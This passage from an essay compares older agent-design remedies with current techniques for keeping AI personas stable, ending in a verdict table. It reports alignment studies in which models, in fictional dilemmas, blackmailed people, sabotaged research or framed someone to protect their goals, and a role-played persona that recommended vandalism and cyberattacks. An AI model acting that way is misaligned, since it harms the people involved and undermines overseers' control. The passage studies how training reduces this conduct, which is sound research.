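Combined preferences can work when the conflict is over policy. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a user asked Llama, which was playing an eco-extremist, how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, and Llama recommended vandalism and cyberattacks. When the researchers pushed its activations towards the Assistant, it suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators, which still serve the character's cause but are legal.

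The researchers selected this single example, but it suggests a sensible way to divide the problem. One persona should do the talking, and the competing preferences should together determine what it is willing to do. An assistant built this way could steer a child away from the medicine cabinet while still speaking as a pirate. It would still need a way to drop the voice in an emergency.

### Transitions that explain a change

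The Expressivator made characters show why they were changing activity. An assistant can do this in a sentence, for example by telling the child that it will stop playing a pirate because the child mentioned pills. Like the lamp's frightened look at the Overseer, this shows the user what caused the change.

Unlike the lamp's movements, the sentence stays in the conversation and can affect later replies. It might help keep the new persona in place, or make it less stable by mentioning the old one.

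None of the persona-change experiments described earlier compared announced changes with unannounced ones, so they don't test this remedy. No trial has tested Sengers's original version either.

A trial could use three versions of the same conversation. The assistant would change persona without comment in the first, give the real reason for the change in the second, and add a neutral sentence of the same length in the third. The researchers would ask people why they thought the assistant had changed, and check its later replies for traces of the old persona. The neutral sentence is a control, because any pause might make the change less jarring, even without an explanation.

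Accuracy matters more here than it did for the lamp, whose viewers lost nothing by believing that it had read its schedule. If an assistant becomes less cautious about medical advice and makes up a plausible reason, the transition makes a bad change easier to accept. A transition also requires the system to detect that it is changing. The agents that had stopped being Paul treated him as somebody else from the start, so they had no change to announce.

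### Fewer behaviours, with reasons behind them

Bryson's agent matched a much more complicated one with about a tenth of the machinery. A developer can simplify an assistant by giving it fewer personas or fewer standing instructions, or by using one model instead of two, as OpenAI eventually did in ChatGPT. As in robots, this works because removing parts removes the conflicts they could cause. The evidence is mostly indirect. For instance, one small model kept following withdrawn instructions more often as the number of constraints grew, and a single instruction to be brief made Claude worse at coding.

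Developers can also simplify through training, by trying to give a model one character whose reasons apply across situations instead of teaching it a separate habit for each kind of situation. This is close to Loyall's proposal to design all of an agent's parts together, since training adjusts the whole network at once.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches at Anthropic. The researchers used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could protect its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

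The researchers then generated new examples with an added instruction encouraging the AI to consider ethics and openness. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the replies, which now tended to explain the decision. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) lowered it to about 1%.

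A different and much smaller training set did equally well. It contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. The training examples only showed the model giving advice, but the test required it to act, so what it learned in one role evidently carried over to another. The model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the original test.

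The evidence that the reasons made the difference is weaker. Claude had rewritten every reply in the advice set to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%. But the rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways, including by giving better reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

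They found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. They also found that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what "you" think, a gap that was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the good conduct therefore seems to depend on the Claude persona, and a model that leaves the persona may behave worse. If so, better character training makes it more important to keep the persona stable.

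There is reason for caution about how far such training reaches. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' results agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

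OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives a more direct counterexample. Researchers trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI before the final stages of training. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to the ones they described, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the type of document made little difference.

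Kutasov and colleagues did find that their gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, but they used tasks aimed at harmlessness, which would push the model in the same direction as the documents had. Reasoning training isn't aimed at harmlessness, so both results may be right. The companies also used different models and documents, and neither result shows whether a persona stays stable over a hundred turns of conversation.

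### Verdicts

In this table, a remedy carries over if the current technique works the same way as the old one and there is some evidence that it helps.

| Old remedy | Closest current technique | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Explicit commitments with conditions for ending them | Working prototypes for tasks | Same mechanism, but unproven for personas and harmful where carry-over is the fault |
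| No close equivalent | Activation capping | Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers in two open models, with no overall loss on four tests | Useful as a floor, at an unknown cost to wanted personas |
| Fixed priority with interrupts | Approval steps and interrupts in software; instruction-hierarchy training | Code enforces the first; training improves the second but leaves gaps | Carries over for actions, and only partly for persona and manner |
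| Slowly changing global state | A shared, continually rewritten autobiography, or a counter outside the model | One public demonstration of the first | Possible, but unproven |
| Combining preferences | Scoring an agent's possible next steps | Prototypes for tasks; one selected example of a character with milder methods | Suits decisions about what to do, and probably wrong for choosing who speaks |
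| Transitions that explain a change | Announcing a change of persona and the reason for it | No comparison in the experiments on persona changes | Untested |
| Behaviours that sense and stop one another | Language-model modules that start, halt and rewrite one another | A 14-hour demonstration without a measured comparison | Same mechanism in modular agents, with weak evidence; no counterpart between personas in one model |
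| Fewer and simpler behaviours | Fewer instructions and personas; training one character with reasons | Indirect for the first; large gains on some tests of the second, but mixed results elsewhere | Carries over as a design rule; character training is promising but not dependable |
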